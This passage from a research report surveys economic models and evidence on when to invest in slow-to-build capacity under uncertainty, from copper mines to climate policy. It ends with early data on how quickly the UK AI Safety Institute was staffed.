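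Research also finds that uncertainty leads suppliers to build earlier when they must meet a service standard. Ryan's *Capacity expansion with lead times and autocorrelated random demand* studies a supplier with a fixed lag that must provide a set level of service. Random demand makes the supplier expand earlier, and demand that tends to stay high or low for a while has a similar but smaller effect. In *Capacity Expansion for Random Exponential Demand Growth with Lead Times*, the supplier must keep the expected shortage during the lag below a set share of its capacity. It can do this by starting each expansion when demand reaches a fixed proportion of committed capacity. A binding service standard works much like a high shortage cost, so both results fit the bottom row of the table.

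### A model in which uncertainty always delays

Aïd, Federico, Pham and Villeneuve reach a different conclusion in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*. Their planner also supplies electricity and also looks only at committed capacity, but the loss from a mismatch is half the square of the gap between capacity and demand. There is no fixed cost, so the planner adds capacity in small steps whenever it falls below a minimum. When demand D grows by g a year with the same kind of fluctuations as before, that minimum is

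$$\hat{C} = D + gh - c\rho e^{\rho h} - \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2} - g}{2\rho}$$

where ρ is the discount rate and c is the cost of a unit of capacity, scaled to the loss from a mismatch. The first two terms are the demand that the planner expects when new capacity opens. The third is a deduction because the planner pays now for capacity that becomes useful only later. The last is a deduction for uncertainty.

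The last term doesn't include the lag, so the delay caused by uncertainty doesn't depend on the lag. With growth of 300 megawatts a year and a discount rate of 8%, raising σ from 10 to 450 lowers the minimum by about 310 megawatts, which delays building by about a year. The reversal that Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello found cannot occur.

The lag affects the minimum much more than uncertainty does. Each extra year of construction raises the minimum by about 300 megawatts, while each extra megawatt of σ lowers it by about one. Going from a one-year to an eight-year lag therefore adds about 2,100 megawatts. Nearly all of this covers growth in demand during construction, so the date when new capacity opens barely changes. But a planner who ignored the lag would open new capacity years late, while one who ignored uncertainty would open it about a year early.

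The 2014 preprint of *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* warns that for slow projects, an error about the growth trend does much more harm than an error about volatility (σ). With an eight-year lag and σ at 450, misjudging growth by 100 megawatts a year shifts the minimum by roughly 900 megawatts, while misjudging σ by 100 shifts it by roughly 130 megawatts.

The preprint treats this version of its model as a special case of Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello's, with the fixed cost set to zero. But the loss function is different too, and this matters more for the effect of uncertainty. With a squared loss, the expected loss when new capacity opens is

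$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C - E[D_h]\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(D_h)$$

where C is committed capacity and D_h is demand in h years. The planner can't affect the variance, so surprises during construction raise the cost without changing the decision. The shortcut that causes trouble with a kinked cost would give the right decision here.

A squared loss also treats a shortage of 500 megawatts as being as bad as a surplus of 500, so the planner has no reason to hold a safety margin. The only remaining risk is that demand will fall back and leave capacity that the planner can't remove, which always favours waiting. The squared loss is reasonable if prices can rise in a shortage until customers use less, but not if a shortage means blackouts or if some of those who go without suffer far more than the supplier saves.

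Uncertainty can also encourage building when production is flexible. Aïd and colleagues contrast their model with one by Aguerrevere (2003), in which a firm can leave capacity idle when prices are low and use it when they are high. In Aguerrevere's model, a longer lag makes reserve capacity more profitable, and uncertainty tends to raise investment. Aïd and colleagues consider their own assumption, that firms do not idle capacity, more realistic for nuclear, coal and gas plants, which save little by standing idle.

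Demand also may not grow without limit, as models often assume; electricity consumption in several rich countries has levelled off. Suppose instead that demand tends to return to a long-run level of 20 gigawatts, is now at 10, and closes the gap at a rate of 80% a year. With a one-year lag, current demand has a weight of 45% in the forecast for the opening date, and the planner builds step by step. With an eight-year lag, the weight is below 0.2%, so the planner commits at once to almost everything it will ever need, and the deduction for uncertainty practically disappears. If demand closes the gap at only 8% a year, current demand keeps a weight of 53% even over eight years, and it again makes sense to watch how demand changes between commitments.

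## Checking the models against data on real projects

Most studies find that uncertainty lowers investment. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Leahy and Whited, 1996) used a panel of American manufacturing firms and found that they invested less when uncertainty was higher, as models of irreversible investment predict. It found no evidence of the opposite effect, which convex profits could in theory produce. Uncertainty about government policy seems to lower investment too. *Providing Certainty* (2026) cites studies, some as recent as 2025, in which firms invest more when they are surer about future taxes, trade rules or environmental rules.

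These results don't settle what happens to projects with long lags. A firm's yearly capital spending consists mostly of small additions, but the models in which a lag reverses the effect of uncertainty are about a large project that the firm either starts or doesn't. Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, make this point and survey earlier studies of individual projects. Kellogg found that uncertainty clearly discouraged oil drilling in Texas, and Dunne and Mu found the same for refinery expansions. Hurn and Wright's estimate for the North Sea was also negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Favero, Pesaran and Sharma studied the development of whole oil fields, which takes longer, and got different signs from different models. This is roughly the pattern that the lag models predict, but wells, refineries and oil fields differ in many ways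 besides their lags.

### Why a lag is hard to test

A clean test would compare similar projects with short and long lags while uncertainty changed for reasons unrelated to demand. The available data fall well short of that.

The lag is hard to measure. Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, collected construction times for new American plants from newspapers and trade journals. The average was around two years in most industries and didn't vary with the business cycle, which leaves little variation to study. Company accounts don't show the lag clearly either. Time-to-build models restrict how a firm's investment can move from year to year, and *Time-To-Build and Convex Adjustment Costs* (2001) finds that the data are compatible with those restrictions in only five of sixteen industries.

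Lags vary much more in India, where Fernandes and Rigato have records of individual public and private projects worth more than 10 million rupees, or roughly $150,000 to $300,000. The median project took 2.5 years and the mean was 3.5 years, but a tenth of projects took ten years or more. Differences between industries account for only 30% of the variation, so a study that assigns every project its industry's average lag misses most of that variation.

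Some of the remaining variation reflects firms' own choices, as their response to the cuts in bank lending showed. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure to the cuts started 7.5% fewer projects, and its unfinished projects became 6% more likely to be completed in any given period, although firms slowed the projects they had just begun. Researchers who compared lags with starts and ignored credit would find less investment where lags were short, and might wrongly conclude that short lags discourage investment.

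Booms can make long lags appear to encourage investment. When many companies order ships, shipyards fill up and buyers wait longer for delivery. Long lags and heavy investment then occur together, even if the lag itself discourages investment.

The effect of uncertainty is also hard to separate from that of expected demand. In a recession, sales forecasts usually fall just as they become less reliable, so a researcher may attribute to uncertainty a decline in investment that the lower forecasts would have caused anyway.

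Finally, researchers can't observe an investor's threshold. They see the price at which a project started, but have no such price for projects that never started. Counting starts doesn't reveal thresholds either, because volatile prices reach high thresholds more often. Take the 6 million project from earlier sections, with instant building, and suppose its value is now 4 million with no expected growth. Raising volatility from 10% to 20% lifts the threshold from 6.7 to 8.6 million, yet the probability of reaching it within ten years rises from about 8% to 15%. More projects of this kind would start even though every investor was waiting for a higher value.

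### Copper mines

Marmer and Slade provide the most direct evidence that uncertainty can lead owners to start a slow-to-build project sooner. They collected the opening dates of 340 American copper mines between 1835 and 1986. A Bureau of Mines report put average construction time at about two years, so they assumed that each owner had decided to build two years before the mine opened. They compared the year of the decision with the three years before it, when someone owned the deposit but didn't develop it. One of their measures of uncertainty was the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the real copper price over the previous three years. This measure averaged 12%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

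With the copper price and industrial growth held constant, owners were more likely to start building when uncertainty was higher. An increase in uncertainty of one standard deviation raises the probability of a start from 25% to about 29%. The 25% comes from the method, which gives each mine one starting year and three waiting years, so the proportional increase of about a sixth is more informative. In the same version of the estimate, the copper price would have to rise by about a third of its average to have the same effect, though the estimated effect of price varies between versions.

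They also estimated the price that triggers construction, correcting for the fact that this threshold can be observed only when a mine starts. One standard deviation more uncertainty lowers the threshold by 5 to 6 cents a pound, or 11% to 13% of the average price. This estimate could be misleading if copper prices were simply more volatile when they were low. But the timing estimate, which holds the price fixed, also links greater uncertainty to earlier construction.

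The positive effect of uncertainty persists in many checks, including one that excludes the 34 major mines, whose opening might itself have moved the copper price. But with an assumed lag of three years instead of two, the estimate based on the other measure of uncertainty shrinks by about 40% and is only marginally significant.

A more serious limitation is that the study assumes the same lag for every mine. Marmer and Slade show that greater uncertainty was associated with earlier starts in an industry with slow construction, but they can't compare mines that took longer to build with mines that were built faster. They attribute the result to the lag because the standard model, which has no lag, predicts the opposite.

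To examine that explanation, they fitted Bar-Ilan and Strange's model of entry and abandonment to the data. They used a corrected version because Aguerrevere had found in 1998 that the original equations omitted a term in several places. At average costs, the threshold first rises with uncertainty and then falls, and about 58% of the observations lie in the falling part. But the threshold varies by at most 15% across the whole range of volatility, staying between 0.68 and 0.78 in the model's units. For many of the major mines, it falls over the whole range.

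The fitted model implies that owners could recover 97% of their entry cost on average by leaving. Recoverable costs make it easier for uncertainty to encourage investment, as the section on abandonment explained, so this implausible figure may account for much of that effect in the model. Marmer and Slade suggest that the estimated resale values are too high because the model omits things such as debt and the ability to scale down a mine during construction. Owners did have some flexibility near completion. When copper prices fell in early 2013, for example, Chile's copper commission announced the postponement of several mining projects that were due to open that year. The model's explanation for the estimated timing and thresholds depends on the 97% figure, although the estimates themselves don't.

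The sample also includes only mines that eventually opened. In separate work in 2015, Slade found that higher uncertainty reduced the number of copper mines opening each year. Both findings can be true if uncertainty speeds up projects already at the planning stage but diverts money from copper to steadier industries.

The price at which owners started building also does not show when they should have started. Auger and Guzmán (2010) examined 51 investment decisions for copper mines that opened between 1957 and 1999. With a 15% discount rate, fewer than half were well timed, and 36 of the mines should have been at least 40% larger or smaller. Mistakes in timing and size cost the investors about half the NPV they could have earned. Auger and Guzmán judged the decisions with hindsight, so some were probably reasonable at the time. Still, a threshold estimated from investors' behaviour may reflect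 their errors as well as the value of waiting.

### Unfinished houses

American housing is a good test of the option to pause because builders can leave a house half-finished. Oh and Yoon (2017), in *Time to build and the real-options channel of residential investment*, found that the average construction time for a single-family house stayed close to six months from 1984 to 2003, through two recessions. It then rose by a month during the housing boom and by another month during the bust.

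They used census data on 261,184 houses to find out why. The table shows the change in average construction time for houses built for sale:

| What Oh and Yoon hold constant | 2003 to 2006 | 2006 to 2009 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 17% | 29% |
| Location and type of house | 12% | 10% | 22% |
| Location, type of house and regional unemployment | 8% | 17% | 25% |

Regional unemployment is a rough measure of how easily builders could find workers. During the boom, nearly all houses took longer to build, as one would expect if workers were scarce. During the bust, workers were plentiful and most houses took less time than in 2005, but a minority took so long that the average build time still rose.

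Among houses built for sale, these long delays occurred only when the builder had no buyer at the start of construction. Builders who already had a buyer finished faster than before. This fits the prediction that investors will sometimes pause when the price is uncertain but have no reason to once it is settled. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that builders without buyers ran out of credit.

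Oh and Yoon infer the uncertainty that each builder faced by fitting a model like Majd and Pindyck's, with random labour and material shortages added, to the distribution of construction times. Their method finds the value and the threshold together at each stage, which avoids the error in the 1987 calculations. In the working paper, they estimate that uncertainty was about 38% higher in 2009 than in 2003, or a little over 20% higher after adjusting for building costs. In the published version (Oh and Yoon 2020), they estimate that it rose 21.6% between 2002 and 2009, and their model accounts for more than a third of the fall in residential investment. Because the model leaves out credit, any delays that lenders caused could appear as uncertainty.

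The working paper also compares builders who can pause with builders who must keep to schedule. In the model, housing starts in 2009 are 40% below their 2003 level if builders can pause, and 18% below it if they can't. Actual starts fell by about 70%. The model's starts fall further when builders can pause because a builder with a stalled house can't begin another one, so fewer builders are available. In Oh and Yoon's simulation of a fall in prices and a rise in uncertainty, builders who are free to start a house become more reluctant by about the same amount in both cases. The larger fall therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Milne and Whalley's result that being able to pause makes investors less cautious about starting.

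Six months is also only the last part of the lag. *Land development and frictions to housing supply over the business cycle* (Oh, Yang and Yoon, 2024) finds that preparing the land and building the house together take about three years. The evidence on pausing therefore comes from houses already fairly close to completion, and is of little use for understanding how a developer decides whether to buy land.

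### Ships, chemical plants and gas terminals

Research on shipping gives little support to the idea that a lag makes investors start sooner. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, used the resale prices of second-hand ships to estimate what a ship is worth to its owner under different conditions. She then simulated the industry with delivery times that lengthen in busy periods, with constant delivery times and with immediate delivery. Each step towards immediate delivery raised both the level and the volatility of investment, so lags reduce investment overall and make orders respond less to changes in demand. She did not vary the amount of uncertainty, so her simulations can't show whether a lag weakens investors' response to it.

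*Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (Gkochari, 2015) uses data on Capesize ships (large dry-bulk carriers) from January 2000 to May 2013. It finds that removing the delivery lag lowers the threshold value at which a company should invest. This matches the earlier result for projects paid for at the start, but it doesn't show that the lag makes waiting more valuable.

Studies of competition find more support for early starts. *Resolving the Commitment versus Flexibility Trade-off*, by Pacheco-de-Almeida, Henderson and Cool, examines petrochemical plants around the world from 1975 to 1995. One version reports that investment under uncertainty first rises and then falls as construction times lengthen. Another reports a positive effect that weakens only for extremely long lags. Both conclude that uncertainty doesn't always discourage investment, and that competition may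 be fiercer in industries where building takes longer.

Differences between firms in the same industry come closer to the comparison that the copper study lacks. Hawk, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Yeung (2012), in *Fast-Mover Advantages*, examined companies entering the Atlantic market for liquefied natural gas between 1996 and 2007. Companies that could build faster waited longer before entering. Waiting for more certainty was less risky for them than for slow builders, because a rival was less likely to take the market while they were building.

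This supports the prediction that a longer lag can lead to an earlier start, but the reason is the threat from rivals, which most of the models in the earlier sections leave out. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Lee finds in *The Effect of Market-Entry Timing on a Firm's Speed and Cost* that late entrants to the same industry build faster and at higher cost. Some companies may therefore build quickly because they are late, rather than the reverse.

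### Using the evidence in a decision

The evidence supports the usual assumption that uncertainty is a reason to hold back on ordinary capital spending that a firm can adjust a little at a time. But uncertainty could favor either waiting or investing sooner in a single large project that takes a long time to build, so a rise in uncertainty isn't automatically a reason to raise the investment threshold.

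The copper estimate, an 11% to 13% reduction in the threshold, gives some idea of how large the opposite effect can be, but it is a poor default for other projects. The copper industry had almost no environmental regulation for most of the period, and owners could probably abandon a mine cheaply. The option to abandon is worth less to a mine owner who must now pay to clean up the site.

An organisation can check its own record to see whether it can stop a project once it has started. In Brooks's sample, only 9% of firms departed from their construction schedules by delaying or abandoning a project. This could mean stopping was difficult, or that prospects seldom became bad enough to justify it. If an organisation has continued with projects after their prospects collapsed, it should use the threshold for a project that must be finished.

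The data are more useful for estimating the lag itself. If the planner of the 6 million project uses the median Indian construction time of 2.5 years, the threshold is 9.8 million, with even payments and the same rates and volatility as before. The average time is longer, at 3.5 years, because it includes the projects that overran badly, and it raises the threshold to 10.3 million. Jeon and Nishihara's adjustment for an uncertain lag would lower that figure somewhat. If the project turns out to be among the tenth that take ten years or more, the right threshold would have been at least 14.2 million.

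## Deciding whether to wait for a warning when protection takes years

Protective capacity, such as a flood barrier, is useful only if the harm it guards against occurs, and many such harms never do. Waiting for a warning before building is therefore attractive because it saves the whole cost if no harm comes, but the warning may come too late to finish building in time.

A planner considering protection may never need it, unlike the electric utility in the earlier section, which knew it would eventually need more capacity.

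### An illustrative calculation

In this hypothetical example, protective capacity costs c and takes h years to build. A harm arrives with probability p, and each year without protection then costs L. The warning time, w, is the number of years between a clear sign of danger and the moment protection is needed. A planner who waits starts building when the warning comes, so protection arrives h − w years late, or on time if w is at least h.

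Building now costs c whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the harm never arrives, and c + L × gap if it does. On average, waiting is cheaper if

$$(1-p)\,c > p\,L \times \text{gap}$$

The left side is the expected saving from not building something that turns out to be unnecessary, and the right side is the expected loss from being late. Suppose building costs 100 (c), the chance that protection is needed is 20% (p), and each year without needed protection loses 200 (L). The expected saving is then 80, and the expected loss is 40 for each year of the gap, so the two options have the same expected cost when the gap is two years, as with a five-year lag and three years' warning. In that case, building now costs 100, while waiting has an 80% chance of costing nothing and a 20% chance of costing 500, which is 100 for building plus 400 in losses.

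For a given gap, the planner should start now if the probability of harm is above

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c + L \times \text{gap}}$$

With a gap of four years, this break-even probability is 100/900, or about 11%.

The calculation leaves out interest and upkeep. It also assumes that the capacity gives full protection, that a warning always precedes the harm and is never false, and that a planner who starts now will finish before the harm arrives.

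To compare this with the earlier models, suppose the harm would last ten years if nobody built any protection, for a total loss of 2,000. The NPV rule compares building now with never building, so it favours starting once the probability of harm is above 5%. With a five-year lag, the planner should hold out for a probability of 20%, which is a hurdle multiple of 4. The table shows how the answer changes with the lag, still with three years' warning:

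| Building lag | Gap if the planner waits | Break-even probability | Hurdle multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or less | None | 100% | 20 |
| 4 years | 1 year | 33% | 6.7 |
| 5 years | 2 years | 20% | 4.0 |
| 7 years | 4 years | 11% | 2.2 |
| 11 years | 8 years | 6% | 1.2 |

If the planner can build within the warning time, waiting is always best unless the harm is certain. The value of waiting shrinks as the time needed to build grows, and with an eleven-year lag the NPV rule is nearly right.

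For a profitable project that cannot be stopped, the hurdle multiple didn't depend on the lag, because the lag delayed the payoff equally whether the investor started now or later. Here the lag hurts only the planner who waits, as long as a planner who starts now will finish in time. Suppose instead that the harm is four years away and construction takes five. Starting now gives only one more year of protection than waiting for the warning, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. With a nine-year lag it would still be 33%, because the extra four years would delay both planners equally.

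If the harm can't arrive for at least ten years and construction takes five, the planner can put off the decision for five years without risking a gap in protection.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the longest gap at which waiting costs no more than building now, if the probability of harm is 20%. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Longest acceptable gap |
|---|---|
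| Original example | 2.0 years |
| Interest at 2%, with a five-year lag and a harm five years away | 2.3 years |
| Upkeep of 5 a year for ten years before the harm | 3.3 years |
| Capacity prevents only half of the loss | 4.0 years |
| Even odds that capacity built now is out of date when the harm arrives | 4.5 years |
| The planner can recover half the cost if no harm comes | 1.0 year |
| A false alarm in a quarter of the cases without harm | 1.5 years |
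| A false alarm in half of the cases without harm | 1.0 year |

Interest has little effect over such a short period, but ageing matters much more. In that row, out-of-date capacity is useless, and the planner has to start again when the warning comes. Early building then protects only half the time, so waiting is acceptable even with a gap more than twice as long. This favours starting early on parts that last, such as a site or a legal power to act, and leaving equipment that dates quickly until later.

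If a planner responds to every alarm, false alarms are a reason to start building sooner. Even after waiting, the planner will sometimes build protection that isn't needed, so waiting saves less money.

The planner could respond to an alarm more cautiously, but delay reduces protection. With a five-year lag and three years' warning, starting at the alarm gives three more years of protection than starting when the harm arrives. By the break-even formula, starting at the alarm is worthwhile if the chance of harm after an alarm is at least 14%. If a quarter of the cases without harm produce an alarm, half of all alarms are false, but the planner should still act on them because the chance of harm is 50%.

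Suppose the planner could rule out every false alarm by studying each alarm for a year before building. The study would save up to 80 in wasted construction, depending on how common false alarms are, but the extra year of delay would cost 40 on average. The study would be worthwhile only if more than half of the cases without harm produced an alarm.

The case for starting early is much stronger when a warning may not come. Suppose a warning precedes the harm only half the time, and that without one the planner starts building when the harm arrives. With a five-year lag, the gap is two years with a warning and five without, an average of 3.5, and the break-even probability falls from 20% to 12.5%. If warnings never come, it falls to 9%. With a three-year lag, waiting would be the best choice if warnings were reliable, but if they come only half the time, the break-even probability falls to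 25%.

Using a cost per year, L, also makes the strong assumption that a short gap does little damage. Some harms do most of their damage at once. If any gap, even one of a week, costs 2,000, the planner should start now when the probability of harm is above about 5%.

The planner may be able to build in stages. Suppose the first two years of the five-year project are design and permits, which cost 10 of the 100. A planner who completes only that stage now can build the rest within the three years' warning, leaving no gap. The expected cost is 10 plus 20% of 90, or 28, compared with 100 for either building everything now or waiting. The first stage is worth its cost if the probability of harm is above 2.4%. Building in stages here is the same idea as Bar-Ilan and Strange's exploratory investment.

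### When the building time is uncertain

Suppose the warning time is three years and construction takes exactly three. There is no gap, so waiting is best, at an expected cost of 20. Now suppose construction takes either one year or five, with equal probability. The average lag is still three years, but finishing two years early gains the planner nothing, while finishing two years late leaves the harm unchecked for those two years, so the average gap is one year. The expected cost of waiting rises to 60, and the break-even probability falls from 100% to 33%.

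In Jeon's model, an uncertain lag also favours starting sooner, but there it is equivalent to a certain lag slightly shorter than its average. For a planner relying on a warning, the uncertain lag in this example is equivalent to a certain lag of four years, a year longer than its average. The difference comes from the kink in the cost, which also made certainty equivalence fail for the electric utility.

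This effect depends on how the possible lags compare with the warning time. With one year's warning, the average gap is two years whether construction takes exactly three years or has equal odds of taking one or five. With five years' warning, there is no gap in either case. Uncertainty about the lag matters when construction might or might not finish in time. This is likely if the planner chose to wait because the expected construction time just fits within the warning.

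An uncertain warning time has the same effect. If construction takes exactly three years and the warning is equally likely to come one or five years ahead, the average gap is again one year.

Overruns widen the gap further because they also raise the average lag. A planner relying on four years' warning to build something like the Olkiluoto 3 reactor would have expected no gap, but would have finished thirteen years late.

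Starting early gives less protection against an uncertain lag if the harm is close. If construction takes one or five years and the harm is four years away, a planner who starts now still has an average gap of half a year. Starting now therefore shortens the average gap by only half a year compared with waiting for a three-year warning, and the break-even probability is 50%.

### Slow-moving systems in climate economics

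Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy since the 1990s. Governments must decide how much to cut emissions before they know how severe the damage will be, and energy systems take decades to change.

*Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) explains that the theory began in 1974 with a different kind of decision, typically whether to build a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Postponing the dam preserves the valley and keeps the money unspent, so both irreversible effects favour waiting. With climate change the two effects conflict, because cutting emissions requires investment that cannot be fully recovered, while delay adds greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for generations.

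The case that slow-moving systems favour early action comes from Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*. Their planner looks for the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide in the atmosphere below a ceiling. The yearly cost is proportional to

$$x^2 + D^2A^2$$

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the change in that share since the previous year and D is the inertia of the energy system in years. The first term is the cost of maintaining a cut and the second is the cost of making it quickly. With D at 50, raising the cut by one percentage point in a year costs as much as maintaining a 50% cut for that year. With D at 20, it costs as much as maintaining a 20% cut.

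Earlier climate models implied an inertia of about 20 years, roughly the time it takes to replace cars, refineries and power stations. Ha-Duong and his co-authors argued for 40 to 60 years, because new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their potential, and buildings and roads affect emissions for even longer.

The table shows the results at a discount rate of 3%, with ceilings in parts per million (ppm). In the third row, the ceiling is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, and the planner learns in 2020 which it is.

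| Result | Inertia of 20 years | Inertia of 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut by 2020, ceiling known to be 450 ppm | 23% | 24% |
| Best cut by 2020, ceiling known to be 550 ppm | 5% | 7% |
| Best cut by 2020, ceiling unknown until then | 12% | 14% |
| Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997, 450 ppm | 25% | 70% |
| Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997, 550 ppm | 3% | 10% |

Inertia hardly changes the best cut by 2020, but it nearly triples the penalty for doing nothing until then if the ceiling is 450 ppm. The penalty is much smaller at 550 ppm because there is more time to adjust. Without a policy, concentrations would have passed 450 ppm around 2030 and 550 ppm around 2065.

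Uncertainty about the ceiling at least doubles the best early cut, compared with a ceiling known to be 550 ppm, the average of the three possible ceilings. Starting too late for 450 ppm costs more than cutting too much for 650 ppm. With an inertia of 50 years, the best cut by 2020 rises from 14% to 21% if the planner won't learn the ceiling until 2035. That is almost as large as the best cut for a ceiling known to be 450 ppm.

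In this model, being forced to wait can't lower the minimum cost, because someone who can start in 1997 can also choose a plan with no cuts before 2020. Ha-Duong and colleagues give this proof in their reply to a referee. The results therefore show how large the penalty for waiting is, but not whether delay is ever cheaper. The model also treats the ceiling as an absolute limit, which makes late action expensive.

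Ha-Duong's 1998 paper includes climate damage and simplifies the choice. Governments either cut emissions hard at once or stay close to business as usual for two decades. In 2020 they choose a ceiling of 450 or 550 ppm. Climate damage is either low or, with a 10% chance, 7.8 times higher, and governments may or may not learn which before choosing the ceiling.

The table gives the extra cost of early cuts compared with delay, as a percentage of one year's gross world product. A negative figure means early cuts are cheaper.

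| Inertia | Without learning | With learning by 2020 | Option value of early cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 50 years | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 200 years | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The option value in the last column measures how much the prospect of learning improves the case for early cuts. It rises with inertia because governments that have already begun cutting can more easily reach the lower ceiling if the news is bad. But inertia also makes early cuts more expensive relative to delay. It raises the cost of acting too soon as well as the cost of catching up, so a slow-moving system isn't automatically a reason to start early.

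The warning calculation needs a similar adjustment if slower projects also cost more. If a project takes ten years to build and the warning comes three years ahead, there is a seven-year gap in protection. The break-even probability is 7% if the capacity still costs 100, and 12.5% if it costs 200 because it takes twice as long to build as the original five-year project.

Early cuts have a positive option value in six of Ha-Duong's ten cases. Learning doesn't change which choice is cheaper in any of the ten, though he attributes this to allowing only two near-term choices. The probability of severe damage has a much larger effect than inertia. With learning, early cuts cost more than delay if that probability is 2% (by 1.52% of gross world product) or 10% (by 0.26%), but less if it is 50% (by 6.05%).

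### The case for waiting to cut emissions

Other economists found that the irreversibility of spending on emission cuts mattered more than the irreversibility of climate change. Ha-Duong quotes Charles Kolstad's 1994 conclusion that the irreversibility of investment had the stronger effect unless climate change was catastrophic. He also cites Alistair and David Ulph, who found that for most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now.

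Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives a numerical example. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year and can pay $2 billion to stop for good. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, a figure that has no trend but fluctuates with a volatility of 20%. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Under the NPV rule, the country should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton, so it should already have acted. The optimal threshold is $32, a hurdle multiple of 2, and it rises to about $60 if volatility is 40%.

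Pindyck also accounts for the benefit of avoiding pollution that stays in the environment. If the pollutant never decayed, the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21. The NPV threshold would fall in the same proportion, from $16 to about $11, so the hurdle multiple would still be 2. In this model, permanent pollution is a reason to act at a lower level of damage, but it doesn't reduce the value of waiting for information relative to the NPV rule.

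A building lag wouldn't change the multiple either, as with other projects that cannot be stopped. If the country had to pay the $2 billion ten years before emissions stopped, the threshold would rise to about $48 and the NPV threshold to about $24.

The two sides make different assumptions about what happens after a late start. In Pindyck's example, the country can stop all emissions at once, at the same cost in any year. Each year of delay adds a year of emissions but doesn't make the remaining work harder. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade's planner can't exceed the ceiling and has to cut faster after a late start, at a cost that rises with the square of the speed. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) combines irreversible climate change with irreversible investment. Irreversible climate change adds an option value to early action as long as there is some chance of reaching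 a climate limit, while irreversible investment weighs against early action.

Models that include both effects can still rank them differently. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, find that the best long-run level of investment is higher when pollution doesn't decay, but doesn't depend on how hard the investment is to reverse. Their model leaves out learning, however, which is the main reason to wait. They also consider the long run less important for greenhouse gases than how soon to begin.

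More recent work examines the sources of inertia in more detail. *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* (Grubb, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best current effort and the cost of delay both depend on inertia, on innovation that follows from cutting emissions, and on how far early choices shape later ones. In *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026) model the difficulty of expanding clean energy and retiring fossil-fuel assets. Using data on firms, they find that some of the most polluting assets can be retired early at low cost, so the best policy is still to act quickly. A single figure for the inertia of a whole system can hide parts that are cheap to change now. Modelling a protective project with a single lag can likewise obscure a cheap first stage.

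A planner can also reduce the cost of starting too soon by avoiding permanent commitments. Kolstad's 1996 article, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is more flexible. For protective capacity, a planner could lease a building instead of buying one, or choose equipment with other uses. If the planner can recover half the cost when no harm comes, the longest acceptable gap in the warning calculation falls from two years to one.

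### When the people who must build are busy

In the models so far, a planner who waits can start building as soon as the warning comes. In practice, the engineers, officials or contractors may be busy with other projects. Heyes and Kapur study this problem in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (2023). In their model, a planner faces a series of projects and can postpone any of them to learn more about its environmental effects. But the planner can carry out only so much work at once, so a postponed project competes with those that arrive later.

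Postponing then carries two risks. The planner may never return to the project, even if it turns out to be good, or may return to it and delay newer projects that matter more. Deciding early avoids both risks. Heyes and Kapur call this advantage a bonus for "keeping the desk clear", and it partly offsets the option value of waiting.

The bonus is larger when future projects are likely to be important, or when their importance varies more. It is smaller when the planner expects that more time would improve future projects, perhaps because those projects can then wait as well. The bonus applies to any early decision, whether to build or to refuse, because either one frees the planner to consider the next project.

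Congestion makes the lag longer after a warning than before it. If the planner with a five-year lag and three years' warning has to wait a year for builders, the gap grows from two years to three. The expected cost of waiting rises from 100 to 140, and the break-even probability falls from 20% to 14%. A queue is especially likely if the warning is public, because everyone who postponed similar work will want the same builders at once. A planner who estimates the lag from projects built in quiet years will then underestimate the gap.

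## Estimating how long AI safety capacity takes to build

A planner who relies on a warning needs to know whether the building lag is longer than the warning time. For AI safety capacity, the best evidence is the dates when governments and companies announced new bodies, staffed them and first used them.

These dates include time spent deciding as well as building. In the models, the lag h starts when construction starts, but a planner who waits for a warning must first decide how to respond. If deciding takes d years, protection arrives d + h − w years late, where w is the warning time in years. With three years' warning, a body that takes two years to build is ready in time if its founders decide within a year, and a year late if they need two. Founders can shorten the total by starting some of the work before the decision is final.

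The length of the lag also depends on what counts as in use. An institute may run its first test within a year of its announcement but several years later still lack the legal power to demand a model.

### Government institutes

The British government decided quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the November 2022 release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". About five months later, in April 2023, ministers announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

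When the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The table shows how the team grew, using the figures that it published at each date:

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
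|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | | over 50 |
| October 2023 | | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | |
| Mid-2026 | over 100 | |

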